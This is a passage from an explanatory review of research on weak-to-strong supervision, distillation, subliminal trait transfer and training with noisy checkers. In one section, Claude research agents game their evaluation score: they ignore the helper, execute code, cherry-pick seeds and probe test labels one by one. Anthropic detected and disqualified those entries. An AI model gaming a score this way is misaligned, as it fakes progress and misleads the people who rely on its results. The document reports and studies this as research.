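The remaining three methods select, order or soften the labels. One trains first on the half of the labels in which the helper was most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate, which alone gave 0.68. Wen and colleagues describe another, "overlap density" (0.75), as an example of an alien idea, although Shin and colleagues had published a measure of that name in 2024.

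### Transfer, and attempts to game the score

The researchers next applied two of the best methods to new tasks, retuning only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the learner worse on code. Wen and colleagues think it failed there because it relied on the untrained learner's predictions, which were much weaker on code.

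Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayes'-rule method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out those preferences badly, since they asked the model to choose A or B without letting it reason first. In August 2026, Anthropic reported better transfer on a different problem, reducing ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. The agents' best methods for that problem also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

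The agents often tried to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the helper. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one test answer at a time and checked whether the PGR rose to find the correct label for that question.

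Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries like these. But the agents could still submit as many predictions as they liked and keep whichever scored best, which favors methods that happen to suit the test questions even when there is no deliberate cheating. The transfer results are better evidence than the 0.97 because the researchers settled on the methods before trying them on the new tasks.

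### Training a model to recognise good labels

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) try to remove bad labels before the learner trains on them. The helper first answers questions whose correct answers are known. A small network, the trust function, takes the helper's activations at the end of each answer as input and learns to predict whether the answer is right. The helper then labels new questions, the trust function scores those labels, and the learner trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

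These are some of the resulting accuracies, in percent. "Unfiltered" learners trained on the same number of helper labels, chosen without regard to trust.

| Task and learner | Helper | Learner before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
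| Competition maths (AIME), Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Maths (MATH-500), Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtering helped in every row, but by very different amounts. For OLMo2-13B on general knowledge, it accounted for nearly all of the improvement. For Llama, training on unfiltered labels was worse than no training, while training on filtered labels came close to training on correct ones. On AIME, where the learner trained by reinforcement learning, filtering added little, and about 31% of the labels that passed the filter were still wrong. On chess, the OLMo2 learner still scored 13 points lower than it did with correct labels.

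In the Qwen3 chess result, filtered helper labels beat correct ones mostly because of which puzzles the filter chose. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles and replaced the 4.7% of labels that disagreed with the dataset, the learner scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. Some of the helper's replaced moves were also good, and a chess engine often rated them above the dataset's official answer.

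The clean ceiling is a learner's performance after training on correct labels for one set of examples. The learner can do better with other examples, so a PGR above 1 may only show that the ceiling came from training on less helpful ones.

The same group then built a chain on chess, starting from the 0.6-billion-parameter helper. Each learner labelled puzzles for the next larger one.

| Training labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
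|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, straight from the first helper | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered, through the chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered, straight from the first helper | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered, through the chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The chain's advantage over a single step grew from 1.5 points to 4.1 with filtering, but shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0 without it. About half of the 4.1 points can be gained without the chain, because a single filtered step from an 8-billion-parameter helper reached 46.1%. The filtered chain is still the clearest sign so far that removing errors at each step lets improvements build up, though the result comes from one task and only a few rounds.

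### How much correct information went in

All three studies used correct labels to train most of the helpers. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets from these checks. Their confidence loss relied on half of the answers in each batch being "yes", which was true because they had balanced the datasets. The Claude agents got most of their extra information from the scoring server, which compared every submission with the correct test labels.

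Trust functions depend more explicitly on correct labels. A trust function for chess was usable after training on 1,000 labelled puzzles, and it improved steadily up to 50,000. For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. In the general-knowledge and main maths experiments, they also used correct labels to decide how many examples to keep, but not which ones. Elsewhere they show how a smaller labelled sample could set the cut-off.

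Some of the general-knowledge results may depend more on the labels used to train the trust function than they appear to. One measure of a trust function is how often it ranks a correct label above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. With the Qwen3 helper, this was at least 0.997 on ARC and OpenBookQA, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on Social IQa. MMLU's large auxiliary training set draws partly on ARC and OpenBookQA questions, so the trust function may have been trained on their answers. A trust function trained on chess scored only 0.56 on general knowledge, so a developer would need new labels for a new kind of task.

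Correct information can also enter an experiment less visibly. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) filters labels for individual reasoning steps by checking whether several helpers agree and whether they also agree on similar steps, but the helpers use the true final answer when they produce those labels. Such results can still be useful, since a few thousand correct labels can cost much less than a full training set. This reliance on correct information fits Li and Cai's finding that unlabelled data alone may not show whether a helper's labels improve a learner.

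A learner with a high PGR can also make many mistakes. On AIME, the filtered learner had a PGR of 0.97 but got almost three-quarters of the problems wrong. The final chess learner had a PGR of about 1.25 but missed more than half of the puzzles.

### Did the learner already know the answers?

The labels may have taught these learners very little. A pretrained model may already be able to do the task, and even faulty labels can show it which task the developer wants. Researchers call drawing out an existing ability in this way elicitation.

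The PGR does not separate elicitation from teaching, because it is measured from the helper's performance, regardless of what the learner could do before training. In the general-knowledge experiment, the untrained Qwen3-14B already had a PGR of 0.78, and training on unfiltered labels raised it to 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure "recovery" from the untrained learner's performance, which gives 87% for unfiltered labels and 101% for filtered ones.

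Burns and colleagues hoped for elicitation, in which a weak supervisor draws out skills a strong model already has instead of teaching it new ones. One of their experiments supports this idea. A linear classifier trained on the learner's activations with correct labels reached 72% accuracy on average, against 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. After they first fine-tuned the learner on the helper's faulty labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, so the faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

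They worried that this might not carry over to harder cases. GPT-4's pretraining data probably contained questions much like the test questions, along with good human answers. A future model's superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out, because it doesn't appear in any human text.

One experiment partly addresses the concern that learners succeed only because they saw the answers during pretraining. It used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label photographs for models that had learned from images without any class labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. One learner reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against 74.9%. Their PGRs, the shares of the gap they closed, were 0.58 and 0.42. So learners can improve on weak labels without having seen the answers in pretraining. But these learners had already acquired useful visual features, so the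 experiment doesn't show that weak labels can create an ability from nothing.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of pretraining more directly, using hundreds of checkpoints saved while the Pythia and OLMo language models were being pretrained. Only the later checkpoints beat their helpers. In the paper's theory, a learner with random starting weights cannot learn a hard task from the available data, even with correct labels. The theory holds that pretraining brings the learner close enough to the right solution for a helper's labels to move it closer, until the helper's bias stops further progress. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that simpler models can beat their helpers without pretraining, and they limit their claim to language models.

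Results on reasoning tasks also suggest that weak supervision elicits abilities the stronger learner already has. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found that helpers with structured reasoning improved stronger learners regardless of the helper's size or the accuracy of its final answers.

But elicitation explains only part of the learner's improvement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) separates the learner's own knowledge from knowledge that only the helper had. On the training questions, the learner's accuracy was 0.56 where a correct answer pointed to elicitation and 0.59 where it pointed to knowledge from the helper. The second figure may partly reflect memorised labels, since the learner had trained on those questions.

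Training on weak labels can also keep a learner from using what it already knows. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large models on moves from much weaker helpers, some solved fewer puzzles than they did without fine-tuning. Llama's drop of almost three points on MATH-500 follows the same pattern.

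## Which mistakes are copied when a learner imitates a helper's outputs

Unlike a label, which gives one answer to a question, a written output contains hundreds of small choices. A learner that imitates it can pick up the helper's habits, such as how it ends a list or which phrases it repeats, along with its knowledge. Which habits the learner acquires depends partly on which model writes the training text and partly on how training measures the difference between the two models.

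Collecting more outputs doesn't remove the helper's consistent mistakes, because they are part of its average behaviour. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) shows that, for a linear learner, averaging k answers to each question divides the error from random variation by k but leaves the error in the helper's average answer unchanged.

### Forward and reverse KL

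In the older form of distillation, the learner trains only on text the helper wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the learner write the answer during training. The helper then scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by the probability it assigns to that token given the preceding text.

Either way, training needs a measure of how far the learner's probabilities for the next token are from the helper's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

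KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × ln[P(token) / Q(token)]

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, but swapping P and Q changes its value. Forward KL takes the helper's distribution as P and so weights each token by the helper's probability for it, while reverse KL takes the learner's distribution as P and weights each token by the learner's probability.

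Suppose a model should list eight items and has written seven. Ending the list there would be an error. The helper makes this error with probability 0.2 and the learner with probability 0.001.

forward KL = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.001) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.999) ≈ 0.88

reverse KL = 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.2) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.8) ≈ 0.22

As the learner's probability of closing the list approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, but reverse KL never exceeds 0.223. Reverse KL therefore only slightly penalizes a learner that never does something its helper does occasionally. But both measures reach zero only when the learner matches the helper and closes the list 20% of the time, so training that fully minimized either one would copy the error in full.

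### A planted error

Li, Jiang and colleagues (*ErrOPD*, 2026) tested whether the direction of the KL divergence affects which errors a learner copies. In their main task, a model is given eight products or reviews and must list them with a score for each. They fine-tuned helpers on lists, about a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. These helpers ended the list early in 19% to 22% of their samples, while the learners did so in at most one sample out of 808.

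Li and colleagues trained the learners with 42 steps of on-policy distillation, using 128 prompts per step. In the forward-KL version, they sampled one token from the helper at each position in the learner's text and trained the learner toward it. In the reverse-KL version, they scored each token the learner wrote by subtracting the learner's log-probability for it from the helper's. For comparison, they also trained learners on helper-written text for 71 steps. The last three columns show how many percentage points each method added to the learner's rate of early closing.

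| Learner | Helper's error rate (%) | Helper-written text | On-policy, forward KL | On-policy, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4 | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0 | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Forward KL raised the learner's error rate by 13 to 23 points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the helper repeated an item's ID and when it put a wrong value in a database query. The pattern also held when helpers made errors more often. With helpers that closed the list early in 48% and 78% of samples, forward KL raised the learner's rate of early closing by 25 and 63 points, and reverse KL still had no effect.

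Training with forward KL mostly transferred single decisions from the helper to the learner. In one test, the helper sometimes added a fixed sentence after a database query. The learners began to write past the end of the query, but none of their 1,444 faulty samples contained the helper's sentence. The helper grades only text that the learner has written, so it can't teach the later words of a sentence until the learner starts that sentence on its own.

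### Why reverse KL passed on so little

Let q be the helper's probability of the error and p the learner's. It is easiest to follow the learner's log-odds, z = ln[p/(1 − p)]. A small training step changes z in proportion to these quantities:

forward KL: q − p

reverse KL: p(1 − p) × (ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)])

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.001, the first is 0.199 and the second is 0.0055, about 36 times smaller. If p is 0.0001, the first hardly changes, but the second falls to 0.0008, over 250 times smaller than the first.

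The factor p(1 − p) comes from the learner's own sampling. In the example, the learner closes the list only once in every 1,000 tries. That try gets a large positive grade, ln(0.2/0.001) = 5.3. The other 999 get a slightly negative grade, which barely changes the odds because the token being discouraged already has nearly all the probability. In the forward-KL version, the helper supplies the targets, and one in five is the closing token.

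Li and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. The first was that reverse KL passed on less of the error because it changed the learner less. At ten times the learning rate, reverse KL changed the learner's weights more than forward KL did, yet passed on far less of the error. The second was that the learner, by chance, might never have written the error during training. A version of reverse KL that scores every possible token at each position, whether or not the learner writes it, also passed on almost none of the error in 42 steps.

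Error decisions made up 0.6% of positions in the Qwen3 learner's text and received about 0.1% of the total reverse-KL gradient, compared with 5% to 14% for forward KL. Li and colleagues then enlarged the reverse-KL update at these decisions alone to match the size of forward KL's, without changing its direction. The learner acquired the error in every run on both pairs of models they tested. This is strong evidence that the size of the update at these decisions explains the difference between forward and reverse KL.

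The formulas predict speed less reliably. They treat each situation separately, whereas a network uses the same weights everywhere, so training on one kind of text also shifts its behaviour on others. For the clean Qwen3 learner, the reverse-KL formula predicted a rise of 1.7 points, but the actual rise was about zero. It also wrongly predicted that no learner would acquire the error within 210 steps.

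### How rare errors still get through

Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs with reverse KL acquired the helper's early-closing error. These three ended up closing early in 17% to 20% of samples, close to the helper's 19.4%, while the other five stayed at or below one in 800. The delay before runs acquired the error also varied between model families. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs acquired it.

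The delay almost disappears if the learner already makes the mistake occasionally. Qwen3 learners that started with the error in 0.11% of samples reached at least half the helper's rate within 42 steps, while those that started at 0.05% did not. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. A developer who checked a few hundred outputs could easily miss an error that rare and conclude that the learner was safe from it.

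A learner can also pick up a rare error while a helper corrects a common one. Li and colleagues built a learner that often ran past the end of the list but never closed it early. A helper with a planted error corrected the overrun but also raised the learner's rate of early closing by 9 points. A helper without the planted error corrected the overrun just as well and passed on almost no early closing. The learned tendency to close lists had carried over from the eighth item to the seventh.

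Some developers try to make the learner surpass its helper by exaggerating the difference between the helper and the learner's starting version. This amplifies an error once it has begun to transfer. In one case, the learner started with a 1.3% rate of early closing. Ordinary reverse KL raised that rate by 20 points, and a version that exaggerated the difference by 40% raised it by 48 points, to far above the helper's own rate.

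Many evaluations can hide copied errors because they use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. An error with a 20% chance never appears if the correct token has the other 80%. The Qwen3 learners looked nearly perfect under greedy decoding, but in sampled outputs they made the helper's error as often as the helper did. Greedy decoding did reveal some of the damage in the Llama and Olmo learners. Li and colleagues recommend measuring error rates on sampled outputs and checking before distillation how often the learner already makes each of the helper's errors.

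Choosing reverse KL does not have to make the learner worse, at least in short runs. For every forward-KL checkpoint that carried the error, Li and colleagues found a reverse-KL checkpoint of similar or better quality with far less of it. But the errors were artificial, and each depended on one token. In a mathematics run with about 57 times as much training, learners picked up phrases from the helper that they had never used before. Li and colleagues also did not test whether reverse KL delays the learner in picking up useful habits it lacks. It probably does, because the formula treats good and bad tokens alike.

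### Wrong predictions transfer more than right ones

A learner that also trains on correct labels can still copy its helper's errors. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) trained over 4,000 small models on images, audio and text. It compared learners trained on a blend of true labels and the helper's probabilities with models trained without a helper, and with models whose "helper" gave every class the same probability. It then measured how much imitation raised the learner's agreement with its helper on new inputs, separately for inputs the helper got right and inputs it got wrong.

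In most cases where imitation made a clear difference, the learner's agreement with the helper rose more on predictions the helper got wrong than on those it got right. For a small model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare, agreement rose by up to 10 points where the helper was wrong and by just over 2 points where it was right.

The training target helps to explain this. If α is the weight on the helper, the blend is

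target = (1 − α) × true label + α × helper's probability

With α = 0.9, a helper that assigns 60% probability to a wrong class raises the target for that class from 0 to 54%. Where the helper is certain of the true label, the target is the same as without a helper. So the helper affects the learner only where its outputs differ from the labels. When an image helper had fitted its training labels almost perfectly, imitation raised the learner's agreement with its wrong predictions by only about 0.2 points. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the helper on distorted copies of the images, it fitted the labels less closely and was more accurate on new images, but the learner's agreement with its wrong predictions rose by about 12 points.

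The asymmetry is less alarming because separately trained models already agree on most of the inputs they get right, so that agreement has less room to rise. The Shakespeare learner was also slightly more accurate than a model trained without a helper (58.3% versus 57.4%). But in many of the image and audio experiments, the uninformative helper produced the most accurate models, so the benefit there came from softer targets, and the real helper's knowledge added little.

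A more direct test used a helper trained on text in which "tha" had replaced every "the". The learners trained on both normal text and this helper's probabilities. Given prompts that ended in "th", learners that relied mostly on the helper (α = 0.9) wrote "tha" 436 times on average and "the" 344 times. Models trained without the helper wrote "tha" 106 times and "the" 665 times. At α = 0.1, the helper had no visible effect.

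Dividing a model's scores by a larger number, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities makes the probabilities more even. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 reduced the copying of errors, but it reduced the benefit by a larger proportion. The largest gain in agreement fell from 6.3 points to 2.2 on wrong predictions, and from 1.9 to 0.1 on right predictions.

Wider learners also copied more errors in the study by Mason-Williams and colleagues, whereas Burns and colleagues found that larger learners copied fewer. The learners in the Mason-Williams study were never larger than their helpers and had no pretraining. Extra capacity let them match the helper more closely, but they had no knowledge of their own to correct its errors.

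A falling imitation loss does not reveal inherited errors, which can be detected only by comparing the learner with the truth. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026), the truth depends on a factor that the helper cannot represent. As that factor becomes more important, the learner's training and its measured distance from the helper stay exactly the same, while its distance from the truth grows. This is the same inherited error as in the linear theory, but the paper proves it for a nonlinear network.

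### Using the helper to find the learner's errors

A biased helper may be more useful for finding errors in the learner's answers than for supplying answers to copy. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) applies this idea to numerical predictions. The method computes the learner's errors on some correctly labelled examples, trains the helper to predict those errors, and uses its predictions to correct the learner on unlabelled inputs. It then repeats this with the corrected learner.

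Suppose a helper always predicts half the true value of whatever quantity it is trained to predict. If the truth at some input is 8, the helper predicts 4, and a learner that imitates it also ends up at 4. With the new method, the helper predicts the learner's error instead. A learner that starts at 0 has an error of 8, so the helper predicts 4 and the learner moves to 4. The remaining error is 4, so the helper predicts 2 and the learner moves to 6. Further corrections take it to 7 and then 7.5, so the learner still approaches 8, but more slowly than it would with an unbiased helper.

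For a standard family of smoothing methods, Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that their procedure learns as fast as any method can, while plain imitation keeps some error no matter how much data it has. Their procedure requires correct labels and a helper that can be retrained in every round, so it doesn't work for someone who has only a finished helper's answers. It also can't remove an error that the helper can't detect at all. In the example, a helper that predicted none of the error would leave the learner at 0.

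Language models show a similar gap between answering and criticising. On-policy distillation relies on the helper giving good advice from any point the learner reaches. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this on 85 wrong solutions that a 1.7-billion-parameter learner gave to maths problems its 4-billion-parameter helper could usually solve. The helper solved the problems 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but 29% of the time when it had to continue from seven-eighths of the way through the learner's solution. The share of its continuations that ended in the learner's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Length alone does not explain the drop in accuracy, because the helper stayed at least 93% accurate when it continued correct solutions.

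The helper could still identify mistakes when asked to look for them. Another model, which had the correct answers, judged 73% to 81% of the errors the helper pointed out to be genuine, and the share was about the same where the helper rarely continued correctly. These figures don't measure how many errors the helper missed.

The paper's method, CriticOPD, uses the criticisms in training:

1. The helper reads a wrong solution along with the correct answer and lists the errors.
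2. The learner keeps its text up to the last error and rewrites the rest with the list in view.
3. The helper grades the new text, also with the list in view.
4. The learner trains on those grades without seeing the list, so that it learns to recover unaided.

Across six maths benchmarks, this method raised average accuracy from 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 54.7%, and from 34.8% to 38.9% for a smaller learner. Leaving the correct answer out of the feedback lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Leaving out the critique but keeping the answer lowered it by 5.9 points, to below the level of ordinary distillation. Most of the benefit therefore came from the explanation of the error, though the method still used correct answers to decide which solutions needed rewriting.

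### Traits hidden in unrelated data

All the errors so far appear somewhere in the helper's outputs or probabilities as recognisable mistakes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a learner can also acquire a helper's trait from data that have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their main experiment:

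1. A hidden instruction tells the helper that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. The helper continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A copy of the same base model, without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask this learner for its favourite animal.

A Qwen learner named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in up to 50% when it trained and answered under Qwen's default instructions. In other experiments, learners picked up misaligned behaviour and attitudes toward politicians in similar ways.

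The effect is most reliable when helper and learner start from the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers called activations. They found that the hidden instruction acts much like adding one fixed list, a steering vector, to the helper's activations. The vector makes the model favour cats, for example, but it also slightly changes which digits it tends to produce, in a way that depends on how the particular model is built. Filtering out mentions of cats leaves the digit pattern in place. A learner with the same base can reproduce that pattern by acquiring a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, the same digits don't correspond to that vector.

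Several experiments support this account. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the vector while the instructed helper was writing its numbers, the learner acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a helper without the instruction, the trait transferred. Undoing the matching change in a trained learner removed more than half of the trait. In tests with 16 animals, the preference mostly failed to transfer when an animal's vector did little to change the model's stated preference. Random vectors also passed from helper to learner, but they produced no trait because they had no meaning. Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains the whole effect.

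### Is it only a product of one training method?

Nearly all of these experiments on open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. The correction has a limited "rank", roughly the number of independent directions in which it can change each set of weights. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights.

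How often the learner copied the helper's preference depended heavily on the wording around the question. Nief and colleagues trained a learner on numbers generated by a helper that preferred wolves, under a system prompt (a standing instruction) that called the learner ChatGPT. The learner named wolves in 98% of answers when the same prompt preceded the question, in 13% with no system prompt, and in 1% with a prompt that called it Qwen. The researchers conclude that the effect is a fragile artefact of the training method.

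Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of three models. Both groups can be right, because Blank and colleagues' account concerns what the learner acquires, while Nief and colleagues' results concern the conditions under which it does so. Calling the effect an artefact overstates the evidence, though. Cloud and colleagues found it in small networks without these conditions, and also in OpenAI models, for which OpenAI does not disclose the fine-tuning method. LoRA is also common, so an effect limited to it would still matter. In Llama 3.1, Blank and colleagues saw the effect but Nief and colleagues did not.

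*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) provides further evidence against a strict reading. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make a filtered set of numbers most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they recovered named the helper's favourite animal. The search also worked on data from which learners had acquired no trait, so those data contained information that ordinary training had not passed on. When they instead trained only the part of the learner that converts tokens into activations, or added meaningless tokens to its prompt, some of these models did acquire the trait. A learner's failure to acquire a trait under one training method therefore doesn't show that the data contain no information about it.

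Testing a learner only for the helper's own trait can also miss an effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave helpers preferences for different colours, cities and animals, then measured how much more likely the learner became to give each possible answer. In 75% of cases, another answer, often a related one, gained more than the helper's preferred answer. A preference for emerald raised the learner's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". They saw similar groupings of answers when the helpers wrote random tokens, chemical element symbols, maths solutions or Python code, but the helper and learner always shared a base model.

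### What a filter can remove

A content filter checks one example at a time, so it can remove errors that are visible in a single example. A program that counts items would catch every list that a helper ended too early, so the learner would train only on complete lists. A filter can also remove an explicit mention of wolves or a maths solution with the wrong answer.

The same filter helps much less in on-policy distillation, where the learner writes the text. The learner's lists may all be complete when training begins. The error is in the probabilities the helper uses to grade them, so there is no faulty example to discard. A developer would have to inspect those probabilities directly or test the learner as it trains.

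The number sequences carry a trait through a pattern that exists only across thousands of individually harmless examples, so a content filter can't remove it. Stricter format rules don't help, because the numbers already obey them. Using a learner with a different base model usually helps, but Hu and colleagues cite work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different base models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. A trait can also come from text that no helper wrote, if someone selects real examples because they fit a hidden prompt.

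Hu and colleagues' search examines the dataset as a whole. When affected data was mixed with unrelated data, the search identified the trait whenever the mixture still changed the learner's behaviour. Their proof that the original prompt fits the data best assumes that a prompt produced the trait and that the outputs are unfiltered. In practice, the search still worked on filtered outputs, but it was less reliable when a steering vector had produced the trait.

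## Training against a checker that makes mistakes

A checker only marks answers right or wrong, so the learner can't pick up writing habits from it. But if the learner writes a kind of wrong answer that the checker accepts, training makes that kind more common.

Training pushes each answer up or down by its mark (1 or 0) minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When all the answers in a group get the same mark, every mark equals the average, so the learner gets no signal from that question.

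### What the Youden index predicts

A checker's Youden index, J, is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed that when the checker's mistakes are random, the learner gets better if J is positive and worse if J is negative.

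Call p the probability that the learner answers a question wrongly, q the average mark, and σ the standard deviation of the marks. On average, the two kinds of answer receive these pushes:

right answers: (share of right answers accepted − q) / σ

wrong answers: (share of wrong answers accepted − q) / σ

The average mark cancels when we subtract one from the other, which leaves a gap of J/σ. The learner can only act on this gap when it samples both kinds of answer, so the log-odds of a wrong answer fall at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) × J/σ. (The same factor p(1 − p) kept reverse KL from passing on rare errors.) Converting log-odds to a probability multiplies by p(1 − p) again:

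rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the learner gives some right and some wrong answers. Wrong answers therefore die out if J is above 0, keep the same share if J is 0, and take over if J is below 0. Rad and colleagues also treat questions with many right and wrong ways to answer, which adds a factor that changes how fast the share of wrong answers moves but not its direction.

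Suppose half of the learner's answers are wrong and the checker has the error rates above. The average mark is 0.45 and σ is about 0.50, so J/σ is about 1. With a perfect checker, σ is also 0.50 but J is 1, so J/σ is 2. The learner therefore improves about half as fast with the faulty checker as with a perfect one.

Rad and colleagues estimate from this that training with J = 0.5 requires about twice as many steps, but the slowdown grows as the learner improves. By their formula, training with the same checker runs at 31% of the speed achieved with a perfect checker when a tenth of the answers are wrong, and at 11% when one in a hundred is. With a perfect checker, the marks become more alike as the learner improves, so their spread, σ, shrinks, and dividing by σ magnifies the differences that remain. False rejections keep σ large, which limits this magnification. Late in training, the share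 of wrong answers falls roughly as 1/t² with a perfect checker, where t is training time, but only as 1/t if the checker rejects some right answers.

Even a perfect checker can't help if the learner never writes a right answer to some question. In that case p is 1 and the formula gives a rate of zero, because there is nothing to reinforce. Learning is also very slow when right answers are rare. With a perfect checker, a learner that is right 1% of the time starts out learning about 127 times more slowly than one that is right half the time.

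### Does noise change only the speed?

According to this theory, random mistakes don't affect where the learner ends up as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. These are the results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs:

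| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. But at J = −0.1 the learner lost nearly all its accuracy, even though the formula predicts change at only about a fifteenth of the speed with an error-free checker. Rad and colleagues suggest that the learner's answers may have grown past the length limit. The software marked such answers 0 even if they were right, which would have lowered J further.

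The two runs at J = 0.3 show that J isn't all that matters for speed. If we treat every problem as having the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives 52% of the clean speed when all the mistakes are false rejections and 23% when they are all false acceptances. The actual gains were 40% and about 23% of the clean gain. When most answers are wrong, false acceptances add far more noise to the marks than false rejections do. The order reverses once most answers are right. (Rad and colleagues cite their late-training formula in support of the result, but that formula favours false acceptances.)

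Training stopped after two passes through the data, when every noisy run was still behind the clean one, so these runs don't show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found a much smaller loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the marks of every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With marks reversed for 40% of questions, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct marks. Training collapsed when they reversed the marks for half of the questions, where J is 0.

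When the marks are reversed on 40% of questions, J averages 0.2. It is 1 on the correctly marked questions and −1 on the reversed ones, where training pushes the learner toward wrong answers. Any recovery on a reversed question must therefore come from what the learner picks up on other questions, which it can reuse because the same weights handle them all. Repeated training on the same reversed questions might undo the recovery, since networks can memorise individual wrong labels. The published runs don't test this because they cover less than one pass through the 57,000 problems.

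Other results suggest that this learner needed little information about correctness. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to", accuracy peaked at 70.21% but later fell as the model began to reason for too long. They conclude that training mostly drew out reasoning the model had learned in pretraining. The benchmark may also have been in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

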